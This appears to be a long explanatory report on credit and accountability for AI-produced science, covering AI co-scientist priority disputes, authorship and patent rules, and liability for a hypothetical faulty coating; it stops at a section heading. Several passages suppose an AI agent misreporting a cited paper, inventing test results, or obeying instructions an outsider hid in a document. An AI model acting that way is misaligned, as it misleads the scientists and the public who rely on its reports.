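
Priority is recognition for having an idea or a result first. Nobody awards it officially, and other scientists mostly judge it by publication dates. Authorship means being listed as an author under the journal's conditions, and it brings responsibility for the paper's contents. Inventorship is the legal status of having conceived an invention claimed in a patent, and naming the wrong people can invalidate the patent unless someone corrects the error. An acknowledgement is a note in which authors thank someone for help or name a tool they used, and it brings no rights or duties.

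If a colleague had already worked out what drug to make and how, the technician who makes it may be an author of the paper without being an inventor. Both may lose priority to a rival who published a month earlier. Similarly, an AI system could produce an idea before any person does, but that would not settle whether it should be an author.

### A hypothesis that a laboratory had already confirmed

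Co-Scientist's best-known idea came from the test in which it matched the unpublished answer of José Penadés's team at Imperial College London. Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa study cf-PICIs, which are stretches of DNA in a bacterium's chromosome that can spread to other bacteria with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a protein shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. A cf-PICI makes its own shell but has to take a tail from a phage.

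Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in several species. The Imperial team found through experiments that this happens because a cf-PICI can use tails from different phages, and each tail lets it into a different set of bacteria.

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers asked the AI co-scientist to explain how cf-PICIs exist across multiple bacterial species. Its top-ranked answer was that they interact with a variety of phage tails. Google DeepMind reports that Penadés at first thought someone had compromised his computer, and emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system had not had access to his work.

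Co-Scientist did have much of the background, though. Michael Le Page reported in *New Scientist* in March 2025 that the material given to the system included the team's own 2023 paper, whose title already said that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. At the time, the team thought a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also pick up tails outside the cell. Le Page suggested that Co-Scientist may have found the answer because it missed this supposed limit, which had held the experts back. Penadés agreed that the pieces were all in print, but said they were scattered and the system had put them together.

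The missing step looks small. Microbiologists already knew that cf-PICIs use tails from phages and that a tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter, so using tails from several phages would explain how cf-PICIs spread across species. But the specialists did not take that step when they wrote their 2023 paper. Someone without their assumption might well have done so, which is an advantage of asking an outsider, human or AI.

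It is harder to judge how much the question helped, because the people who wrote it knew the answer. Their choice of what to ask and which papers to attach could have unintentionally narrowed the search. A stricter test would have an outsider write the questions and cover many unpublished results, so that one lucky match could not decide the outcome.

The Imperial team has priority by any ordinary standard, because it had the idea earlier and had experiments to support it. Co-Scientist reached the hypothesis independently but did not show that it was true. Penadés told the BBC that his laboratory had never thought of one of the other four explanations and had started working on it. If that one turns out to be right, Co-Scientist will have a better claim to having had an idea first. Penadés and Costa know the subject better than almost anyone, but they are not neutral judges of how impressive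 the match was, because both are co-authors of Google's preprint. The preprint does not list Co-Scientist as an author.

### The CRISPR-like system in viruses

The Imperial researchers took part in the test and do not dispute its outcome. The first discovery from Anthropic's new biology laboratory has been much more contentious. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), published on 23 September, describes an enzyme system that Claude models found in phage DNA "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Researchers first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA.

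Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidates and wrote reports on 20. The one Anthropic announced, called ART, combines a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Anthropic says Claude appears to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner protein.

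Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team noticed the enzymes earlier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that he first found them in 2022, in unusually large phages, and that the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He told The New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. Hunt's CNN article *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". His team had not published any of this work.

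The team had also been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story. Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026) reports that he sees the real issue as whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work.

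Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude was not trained on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team cannot read them. Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberate copying and says he could not prove it. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

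#### What each side could show

Mestre's claim to have known first should be fairly easy to check once he publishes his drafts or shows them to someone independent. His conversations with Claude might help him, since they should carry dates. But scientists usually give priority to whoever makes a result public first, because nobody else can use or check a finding that is kept private. On that basis Anthropic is ahead, having posted a preprint on 11 October. Recul noted five days later that outsiders still could not compare the two bodies of work. A fair history of ART would credit Anthropic with publishing first and, if his drafts bear him out, Mestre's team with an earlier independent discovery.

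Whether his data influenced Claude is much harder to establish, because only Anthropic has the training records. The company published a remark in which one agent called the DNA beside the gene "spectacular" because it could see a row of repeats "by eye". This suggests that the agent noticed the pattern by reading the sequence, but a model that had learned about the pattern in training might write the same sentence.

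Anthropic's descriptions of the human role differ. The company's announcement says that the scientists' involvement "was limited to the initial prompt and the lab work". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report describes an automated search followed by a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". These accounts are compatible if the announcement refers only to the search, but someone who read only the announcement would underestimate what people did. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

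Other biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post endorsed by the head of the drug maker Eli Lilly. According to the post, finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, nobody had published the discovery by October, because Anthropic does not know what ART does. Its laboratory has shown that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during infection, but not that the system edits genes or even that the enzyme is active. The standard is a little harsh, since the early papers that reported the CRISPR repeats still receive credit, though years passed before anyone understood the repeats.

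Mestre has stopped using Claude. Other scientists with unpublished results have the same reason to worry, because they cannot verify Anthropic's denial even if it is accurate. An independent audit of training data would give them better grounds for trust than a company's statement.

### Why an AI system cannot answer for a paper

Neither Co-Scientist nor Claude is an author of the papers about its findings. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) argue that this is right however much of the work an AI system does. They reason that someone has to answer for a paper if nobody can reproduce its data or an image looks fabricated, so an author must be morally responsible for the work.

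Resnik and colleagues say that to be morally responsible for something, one must have caused it, be a moral agent, and have had a duty connected with it. If a three-year-old breaks a plate in a shop, the child has caused the damage, but the parent who failed to watch the child is responsible. AI agents can also cause things to happen, but Resnik and colleagues hold that a moral agent must also understand its duties and be motivated to fulfil them. They see too little evidence of this in present systems, which lack bodies, self-awareness and emotions such as guilt. They add that an author must consent to publication, and that only a moral agent can give valid consent.

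The philosophical part of this argument is open to dispute, as its authors acknowledge. Some philosophers set a lower bar for moral agency, and future systems may differ from present ones. The practical conclusion depends much less on philosophy, because an AI system cannot sign a copyright agreement, testify to a misconduct inquiry or be fired for fabricating data. Even a system with something like a conscience would be a poor author until journals and universities had some way to hold it to its promises.

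Resnik and colleagues give three duties to scientists who use AI agents:

1. Oversee the agents closely, as a supervisor would with a graduate student who is expected to make mistakes and need criticism.
2. Disclose what the agents contributed, including the system's name and version and whether it designed or carried out experiments.
3. Remain accountable after publication by answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting errors and responding to allegations of misconduct.

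They also suggest giving each AI agent a tracking number, like a microscope's serial number. If one version turned out to make a particular kind of error, scientists could find the papers that relied on that version. Developers update their systems constantly, so someone would have to decide when an updated agent needs a new number.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, disputes the first step of the argument, accepting that AI systems cannot answer for papers but denying that authors must do so in practice. Large collaborations lend this some support. In 2015 two teams at CERN published a paper measuring the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors, none of whom could have defended every part of it. Levy's options for reform include making each author responsible only for their own intellectual contribution.

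That would be a sensible rule for large teams, but it does not obviously help an AI system, which cannot answer even for its own part. When a physicist cannot explain an error in a colleague's detector, the journal can ask the colleague who built it, but it has nobody to ask about a measurement that an AI agent invented if no person was responsible for checking it.

### When the human authors only checked the work

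The harder problem for Resnik and colleagues is that the people involved may not qualify as authors either. If an AI agent has the idea, does the analysis and writes the draft, and a scientist reads the result and suggests minor changes, the paper has no eligible author. The AI system cannot be an author because it is not responsible for the work, and the scientist has not contributed enough to be one.

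The most widely used authorship criteria come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations thousands of journals follow. They require all four of the following from an author:

1. A substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data.
2. Drafting the paper or revising it critically for important intellectual content.
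3. Approval of the final version.
4. Agreement to be accountable for the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any questions about its accuracy.

General supervision of a research group and language editing do not qualify someone for authorship. A scientist who only started an agent and edited its English would struggle to meet the first two criteria.

Resnik and colleagues reply that scientists should prevent this by contributing substantially to the research from the start. If it is too late for that, they could add something useful, such as auditing the data, offering another interpretation or repeating an experiment. This works well where the extra work improves the research, but it is less convincing where the result is already complete and correct, because people would then be working only to earn authorship.

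A mathematical paper from November 2026 is close to that situation. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Computer scientists had wanted for decades an algorithm like this one, which makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

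The ICMJE's criteria are for medical journals, but they make a good test. The three people clearly meet the last three criteria. Whether they meet the first depends on whether checking and simplifying a proof counts as analysis. It probably should, because verifying a long argument on a famous problem takes rare expertise, and without it a wrong step could have gone unnoticed. Simplifying the proof also changes what others can learn from the result. A colleague who did both for a human mathematician's proof might well become a co-author, although the person who had the ideas would normally be an author too.

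The paper does create a mismatch that the authorship rules cannot remove. Readers usually assume that the people who publish a theorem had its main ideas. Khanna, Putterman and Song did not, and they dealt with this by saying so plainly. Pennock's earlier essay, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, offers a view of authorship that fits them better than the demand for more human work does. It holds that a scientific author's main job is less to write the text than to authorise the paper as a fair representation of the evidence, which the three did.

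In biology, chemistry and materials science, papers without an eligible author should be rarer for now, because people still do most of the experiments. The oncologists who chose the leukaemia drugs and the staff who tested them contributed to the design and the data, even though Co-Scientist produced the list of candidates. A self-driving laboratory could remove much of that contribution. The scientist in charge might then do little more than choose the goal and check the results, and would have to check them thoroughly to deserve authorship.

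### What journals require

Journals quickly wrote rules on the use of AI in manuscripts. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* (2024) reports that some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author in the winter of 2022–23, and that proposals at the time ranged from accepting AI authors to forbidding the use of AI in preparing manuscripts. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then relaxed the ban that November in favour of disclosure. Guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on integrity, also limits authorship to humans and calls for disclosure of AI use.

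| Body | Why AI cannot be an author | What to disclose, and where |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | It cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality | AI use, in the cover letter and the paper; writing help goes in the acknowledgements, and analysis or figures in the methods |
| COPE | It cannot take responsibility, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright | Which tool the authors used and how, in the methods or a similar section |
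| *Nature* | Nobody can hold it accountable for the work | Use of language models, in the methods; copy-editing is exempt |
| *Science* | It does not meet the criteria for authorship | AI use, in the cover letter and acknowledgements; the tool, version and full prompt, in the methods |

The rules are consistent on authorship but differ on disclosure. Resnik and colleagues report that there is still no consensus on which contributions to disclose, in how much detail, or where. *Science*'s request for the full prompt suits a scientist who asked a chatbot one question. Co-Scientist's agents send one another large amounts of text during a run, so the user's goal and attached files would reveal little about how the system reached its answer. The complete exchange would be more informative, but few readers would read all of it.

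The first rules were also mostly about writing and images, and it is less clear what they require of a scientist who takes a hypothesis from an AI system and then does everything else alone. Newer guidance covers this better. *AI and authorship*, published in September 2026, asks for disclosure of AI used at any point in the research or in preparing the manuscript, explicitly including agents that do analysis. It also asks for the tool's name, version and provider, the period of use and the specific tasks. A scientist following this guidance would have to disclose that an AI co-scientist had supplied the hypothesis.

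Disclosure can distinguish between the roles that AI systems play. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a 2026 position paper for ICML, sorts AI contributions into four levels: tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer. It matches each level to a form of credit. The levels would be hard to apply to a whole project, because the same system might propose the hypothesis by itself and then only tidy the graphs. Listing who or what did each task would be more informative. Many journals already publish such a list for the human authors, and they could add a line for AI systems without making them authors.

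#### A conference with AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, tried the opposite of the journals' rule. It required an AI system to be the first author of every paper and let people join as co-authors, mostly to advise or supervise. AI systems also reviewed the submissions. The conference received more than 300 and accepted 48.

Its most useful innovation for journals was a checklist that required authors to rate AI's contribution to the hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing on a scale from entirely human to entirely AI. Readers can learn far more from these ratings than from the order of the names. But the ratings came from the human participants, who might overstate the AI system's share at a conference for AI authors and understate it at an ordinary journal.

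The experience also supports the argument from responsibility. *Science News* reported that one team used AI to study a change in San Francisco's towing fees, and that the AI repeatedly gave the wrong date the change took effect. A human co-author, Min Min Fong, had to find the correct date in the original source. Listing the AI system first showed readers that it had done most of the work, but a person still had to make sure the work was correct.

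### Who invented a compound that an AI system proposed

Patent law has an older and stricter test than journals do. In the United States, an inventor is a person who conceived the invention, which courts define as forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in the mind. The idea is definite enough if someone with ordinary skill in the field could carry it out without extensive research. For a chemical compound, an inventor generally needs to know its structure and a workable way to make it. Someone who only makes the compound, a separate stage called reduction to practice, is not an inventor.

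In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, ruled that an inventor must be a human being. Britain's Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023. As Resnik and colleagues point out, companies are not inventors either, although they can own patents that human inventors transfer to them.

In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office withdrew its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. That guidance used the courts' test for joint inventors to decide whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention. The Office now applies the ordinary conception test whether or not anyone used AI. It compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and databases. Inventors may use the "services, ideas, and aid of others" without making those others co-inventors. The Office still applies the joint-inventor test when several people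 worked on an invention, but only to decide which of them are inventors.

Suppose a chemist asks an AI co-scientist for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. The system returns one new structure and a workable recipe, which the chemist follows without changes. If a colleague had supplied the structure and recipe, the colleague, not the chemist, would be the inventor. But the AI system that supplied them cannot be an inventor.

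The compound probably has no inventor, in which case nobody can validly patent it. The Office says that a person must have conceived the invention, and on the usual meaning of conception, the chemist only read about the molecule. The chemist could cite the comparison with laboratory equipment to argue that the system was only an instrument, and that a person who uses an instrument to find a molecule has invented it. But a microscope does not give its user a complete and operative invention. The Office's guidance does not bind courts, so only a ruling on facts like these would settle the matter.

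Small changes in the story improve the chemist's position a great deal:

- The proposed molecule breaks down in water, and the chemist works out a different structure that doesn't. The chemist probably conceived the new compound.
- The recipe fails, and the chemist needs months of research to find one that works. The AI system's idea was then not complete, and the chemist may have completed the conception.
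- The system returns 10,000 structures and the chemist picks one. This is uncertain, because selection can take real insight or very little.

Drug repurposing is harder. Because the drug already exists, a patent would usually cover its use against a new disease, and conceiving the invention only requires the idea that the drug treats that disease. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit considered who had invented the use of AZT against HIV. Burroughs Wellcome's scientists had the idea, and government scientists then showed that AZT worked against the virus in human cells. For most of the disputed patents, the court ruled that the government scientists were not co-inventors, because the company had already conceived the invention and did not need to know that it would work.

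By the same reasoning, scientists who only test an AI system's suggestion in a dish would not become inventors of the treatment. They would have a better claim if they worked out something the system had not, such as an effective dose or a group of patients in whom the treatment works, and limited the patent to that.

Patent examiners rarely question whether the people named on an application are the true inventors, because the patent office presumes that they are. A challenge is more likely to come years later, when a competitor tries to invalidate a valuable patent and asks the court for the AI system's logs. A company that uses an AI co-scientist therefore has good reason to keep a dated record of what its chemists contributed.

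A Hypothesis Generation report that anyone can open through a public link may also count as a publication. The United States gives inventors a year to file a patent application after they disclose their own invention, but many other countries allow no such delay, so a laboratory that shares a public link before filing could lose its patent rights there.

Patent law also discourages the openness that journals ask for. Khanna, Putterman and Song could safely write that an AI system had generated their main ideas, but if a chemist wrote the same about a promising drug, competitors could quote the statement in court to challenge the patent.

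## Accountability for errors and harm

A chemist who puts their name to a paper or a patent also has to answer for the result if it is wrong. A party can be responsible for a harm in four senses. It caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without something it did. It is answerable if others can fairly demand that it explain what happened and put things right. It is legally liable if a court can make it pay. It was able to prevent the harm if it could have spotted the problem and had the power to stop it.

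When a carpenter builds a chair that collapses, every kind of responsibility for the failure usually falls on the carpenter. Different kinds can fall on different parties when an AI system proposes a product, a scientist approves it, a contractor makes it and a university hosts the work.

### A coating that peels off a ladder

Suppose a university chemist asks an AI co-scientist for a non-slip coating for ladders. The top-ranked proposal is a rubbery polymer. The system's report cites a paper as evidence that the polymer stays attached in damp air, but the paper describes tests only in dry air. The laboratory would normally test stability by keeping a sample in a damp chamber for six weeks, but the chemist has a deadline and skips the test. A contractor makes and sells ladders with the coating. A year later, it peels off a rung, and the ladder's owner slips and breaks a wrist.

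| Party | What it knew | What it could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the AI system | How often the system misreports papers, if it had measured this | Whether cited papers support the system's claims, across many runs |
| Chemist | That such systems make mistakes, and that nobody had done the damp test | The cited paper and the coating itself |
| University | That its staff used the system, and perhaps little else | Whether one person could skip a safety test alone |
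| Contractor | The recipe and its purpose, but perhaps not that an AI system had proposed it | The laboratory's test results, and samples from its own production |
| Ladder owner | That the shop sold the ladder as non-slip | Very little |

The false claim about damp air, the skipped test and the contractor's decision to sell were all causes of the fall. The AI system is therefore among the causes, but it cannot be held accountable, which is also why it cannot be an author. The chemist could have prevented the injury most easily, by reading one paper or running one test, and is the person the university would ask for an explanation.

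Yet the owner would probably sue the contractor. In most American states, a person can recover money from the maker of a defective product without proving that the maker was careless, so the contractor could have to pay first even if it had followed its recipe perfectly. Whether it could then reclaim the money from the university would depend largely on their contract.

To win against the university, the owner would normally have to prove negligence. American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its cost $B$ is less than the probability $P$ of the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the size $L$ of the loss:

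$$B < P \times L$$

If the damp test costs \$1,000, an injury costs \$100,000, and one untested coating in 200 injures somebody, the expected loss from skipping the test is \$500, so the laboratory could reasonably skip it. If the coatings come from a less reliable source and one in 50 injures somebody, the expected loss is \$2,000, and skipping the test is negligent. An AI's recommendation is therefore a poor excuse for skipping the test, because doubts about the AI make the test more necessary.

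### The argument that nobody is to blame

Some philosophers think that blame can disappear altogether in cases like this. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who introduced it in 2004. Applied to an AI co-scientist, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are fairly to blame for an outcome only if they could foresee it and had some control over it.
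2. The developer could not foresee or control the particular output, because the system learned its behaviour from data.
3. The user could not do so either, because the system may invent facts, misread a request or follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document.
4. The AI system is not the kind of thing that deserves blame.
5. Nobody else was in a better position to foresee or control the output.
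6. Therefore, nobody is fairly to blame for the harm that follows from it.

Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes two camps in the debate since then. "Fatalists" think nobody can close the gap, while "deflationists" think existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty.

The second and third premises are true if foreseeing a mistake means predicting the exact sentence the system will write, but the first is plausible only if foreseeing the general kind of mistake is enough for blame. The owner of an aggressive dog is to blame for leaving the gate open, even without knowing which visitor the dog will bite. Similarly, anyone who uses language models for research should know that these models sometimes misreport papers. The chemist could not control what the system wrote, but could decide whether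 to pass the recipe on.

The argument is stronger when nobody makes a decision between the AI's output and the harm. Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons, which might choose a target without anyone approving the attack. A self-driving laboratory that runs overnight is a milder case, and somebody still decided which experiments the software could start without permission.

Sometimes nobody is to blame because everyone took reasonable care. The coating might have passed the damp test and then peeled because it reacted with a cleaning product in a way no chemist knew about. This also happens with products designed without AI. The owner could still receive compensation, since strict product liability and many kinds of insurance do not depend on blame. Philosophers have also looked for ways to take responsibility without fault. *The Accountability Horizon* cites Goetze's idea of vicarious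 responsibility, which resembles a parent's duty to apologise and pay when a child breaks something.

A more practical worry is what *The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls the "many hands" problem, in which many agents contribute to one result. People can make it worse by assuming that somebody else is checking. A single careful reviewer who catches 90% of faults lets 10% through. Three reviewers who rely on one another, and each independently catch only half, let through

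$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%$$

Adding reviewers can reduce safety if each becomes less careful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for what AI agents do may become too diffuse to have any effect.

### Who should have to check

The usual reply to the gap argument is that anyone who chooses to rely on a system takes on a duty to check it. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (2026), a statement from German researchers who study matter and the universe, says that "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility" and that researchers must remain able to verify the results. This condition is demanding, because it means that a chemist who can't test an AI system's coating in a damp chamber, either their own or a colleague's, should not send it to a ladder maker.

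The objection is that this burdens the people who know least about the system. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) points out that users of generative AI have a limited understanding of how it produces its output, which also weakens their control over the outcome. If the co-scientist gets the test conditions wrong in one citation out of 20, a chemist who sees only a few reports may never notice the pattern. The developer could find it by checking thousands of reports.

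*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) argues that responsibility should depend on each party's control over the action, ability to prevent the harm and formal duties, and on how foreseeable the risk was. Ross King, who built Adam, a robot that chose and ran its own yeast experiments in the 2000s, rejects the view that the scientist who presses the final button is responsible for everything. His reason is that developers, data providers, laboratory operators, institutions and funders know and control different things.

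By these criteria, the developer should measure common kinds of error and tell users about them, and the user should check the particular proposal. Neither can easily do the other's job. The chemist is still mostly at fault for the ladder, because the damp test would have caught the problem whatever the system had got wrong. A developer that knew about the citation errors and didn't tell users would share the fault.

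King also proposes that institutions draw up a "responsibility map" before they use an autonomous system. It would name who may authorise each class of experiment, monitor the work, suspend the system, verify conclusions, investigate failures and report incidents. A map for the coating project would have named who could waive the damp test. But a map can also assign blame to a junior employee who has no real power to refuse. King therefore insists that human overseers need enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene.

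*Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, warns that users may shift their responsibilities onto AI and that developers may use it to evade theirs.

### Developers' terms and the rules for scientists

When Google DeepMind announced wider access to Co-Scientist in May 2026, it wrote that the system does not replace scientific or clinical expertise and that users are responsible for any decisions they make with its outputs. Google Cloud's preview terms and OpenAI's terms for biology research give customers similar responsibilities. In its general terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users to evaluate output for accuracy before using it.

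It is reasonable to make users responsible for decisions that only they can make. But the ladder owner never agreed to these terms. A contract can decide which of two organisations bears a cost, but it cannot normally remove a third party's right to sue. Google DeepMind's statement also leaves open who is responsible for a false claim in the output, as opposed to a scientist's decision based on that claim.

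*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least initially, whoever creates a fully autonomous system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. This arrangement suits a company that runs its own AI scientist and publishes the findings, as Anthropic did with its enzyme system, but it suits Co-Scientist less well because Google does not see what users do in their laboratories.

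Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) also describe a broader division of liability in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. They start from two existing principles: institutions are liable for their employees' negligence, and manufacturers are liable for defective products. They would use detailed records of what each person and agent did to separate design faults from faults in execution. For example, it would be a design fault if a co-scientist specified too thin a coating, but a fault in execution if a contractor applied half the specified thickness. They expect most liability questions to fit current practice, but doubt that there will be enough experts to review everything properly as the volume of research grows.

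#### When an AI error becomes misconduct

Research-misconduct rules cover only a small part of accountability for errors and harm. The revised US rules for federally funded health research, which institutions had to follow from January 2026, define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The person must have departed significantly from accepted practice and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so honest mistakes do not count.

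Skipping the damp test is not misconduct if the chemist says that nobody did it, but writing that the coating passed would be fabrication. The case is harder if an AI agent invents the test result and the chemist publishes it in good faith. The rules define recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. A chemist who knew that the agent sometimes invented data and never looked at the original measurements could fit that definition, but one who made reasonable checks would have a good defence.

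As more scientists learn how these systems fail, it will become harder to claim ignorance of the risk. This benefits users over time only if developers publish their error rates, because scientists cannot guard against weaknesses that nobody has described.

#### Principal investigators and universities

NIH normally awards a grant to the institution, not to the scientist. The institution is legally accountable for the money and for how its staff carry out the project. The principal investigator directs the work and answers to both the institution and NIH. The institution and the principal investigator keep these responsibilities when a doctoral student runs the AI co-scientist.

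Universities also investigate most misconduct allegations against their own staff, and under the US biology policy of July 2026 they can lose funding over one researcher's violation. The risk of losing funding gives them a strong reason to supervise, but also a reason to blame one careless employee for a failure that was partly the university's. If the university bought the co-scientist, trained nobody to use it and let a single person waive safety tests, an inquiry into only the researcher's conduct will miss most of the problems the university could fix.

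### Courts and liability law in 2026

The US government has made liability more important by declining to write new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October, a new federal AI task force told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm, but it did not specify penalties. Legal experts told Eastland that there are few precedents on who must pay for damage by AI agents or how careful developers have to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they instruct a model to do.

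The cases so far concern chatbots rather than laboratories. NTI's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, published in October, lists several. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google settled a case over a teenager's death, to which a chatbot had allegedly contributed. In March, a father sued Google over his son's suicide. In September, British Columbia alleged that OpenAI had failed to alert the police to threats before a mass shooting. A settlement sets no precedent, and a ruling on conversations with vulnerable people would not easily apply to a trained chemist who ignored a missing test.

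American developers could face claims over laboratory harm. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, a submission to the White House, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) cite an analysis by the research organisation RAND that lists negligence, product liability and public nuisance (harm to the public at large) as grounds for claims. They also doubt that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, protects generative AI companies, because an AI system produces the content itself.

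The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive clarifies that software, including AI systems, counts as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Judges can presume some of the required elements if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. A faulty ladder is an easy case under this law. It is less certain that a false sentence in a research report would make the co-scientist defective, especially if a trained chemist was supposed to check it.

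### Safe harbours and insurance

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report of August 2026, recommends safe harbours, which would protect organisations from some legal claims if they use independent audits, thorough red teaming and screening of genetic sequences. It would combine these protections with binding duties, including incident reporting for high-risk AI systems, and would extend biosafety requirements to all laboratories, including cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

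Hopkins and colleagues propose a more detailed plan for dealing with biological harm. The government would write standards for testing AI models, NIST would accredit independent evaluators, and certificates from those evaluators would serve as strong evidence in court that a developer had followed good practice. They criticise a Californian bill, SB 813, because developers could choose the most lenient certifier. They also worry that small companies and academics may be unable to afford the tests that large developers treat as normal.

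The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, has proposed much tougher rules. For some advanced general-purpose systems, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it proved otherwise. Liability would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect the whole sum from any liable party. If a court found the developer 10% at fault for a \$100,000 injury and the other parties were bankrupt, the developer would have to pay all of it.

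Joint liability protects victims better, while a safe harbour gives developers a clearer idea of what to do. A safe harbour is worthwhile only if the specified precautions work, and there is still little evidence that they do. It would be sensible for certificates to expire as systems change, and for developers that hide a known fault to get no protection.

Liability of any kind gives a company too little reason to be careful when a biological accident could cost more than the company can pay. A company worth \$10 million, for example, cannot pay for a \$1 billion outbreak. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more under-resourced laboratories and hobbyists into work with dangerous materials. These groups would be even less able to pay.

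#### What insurers can and cannot do

Insurance could help by compensating victims and rewarding precautions. An insurer might charge a laboratory less if waiving a safety test required a second signature. NTI argues that biology needs special attention because an infectious release can keep spreading without further action by the laboratory. It can also cross borders, making it unclear which country's courts would decide the case and which insurance policies would pay. The AI developer, the researcher and the laboratory each know only part of what happened. NTI wants biosecurity experts, insurers and lawyers to work on these questions before an accident. In a separate proposal, NTI planned to bring insurers together with genomics, synthetic biology and microbiology researchers to discuss standards for reducing risk.

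Many existing insurance policies neither explicitly include nor exclude harm from AI, which insurers call "silent AI". Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in such policies. A university might learn whether its policy covers such harm only after it is sued. Rosanes (2026), in *Life sciences risk is shifting and coverage may not follow*, reports that the insurer Zurich sees gaps in accountability forming as AI spreads through the life sciences. Some insurers are withdrawing from AI risks altogether, according to Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

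One response is for AI companies to insure one another. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. Members would have a financial reason to watch each other closely, though they might also agree on standards that suit them all.

The main obstacle, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, is that insurers cannot reward good behaviour if they cannot model the risk. To model the risk in laboratories, they would need counts of accidents and of AI-proposed experiments, which hardly anyone collects. A writer for LawAI, who works for an AI insurance company, asks whether insurers will spread good practice or merely use legal manoeuvres to protect their customers, though insurers have an incentive to do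 both.

### Records that show who did what

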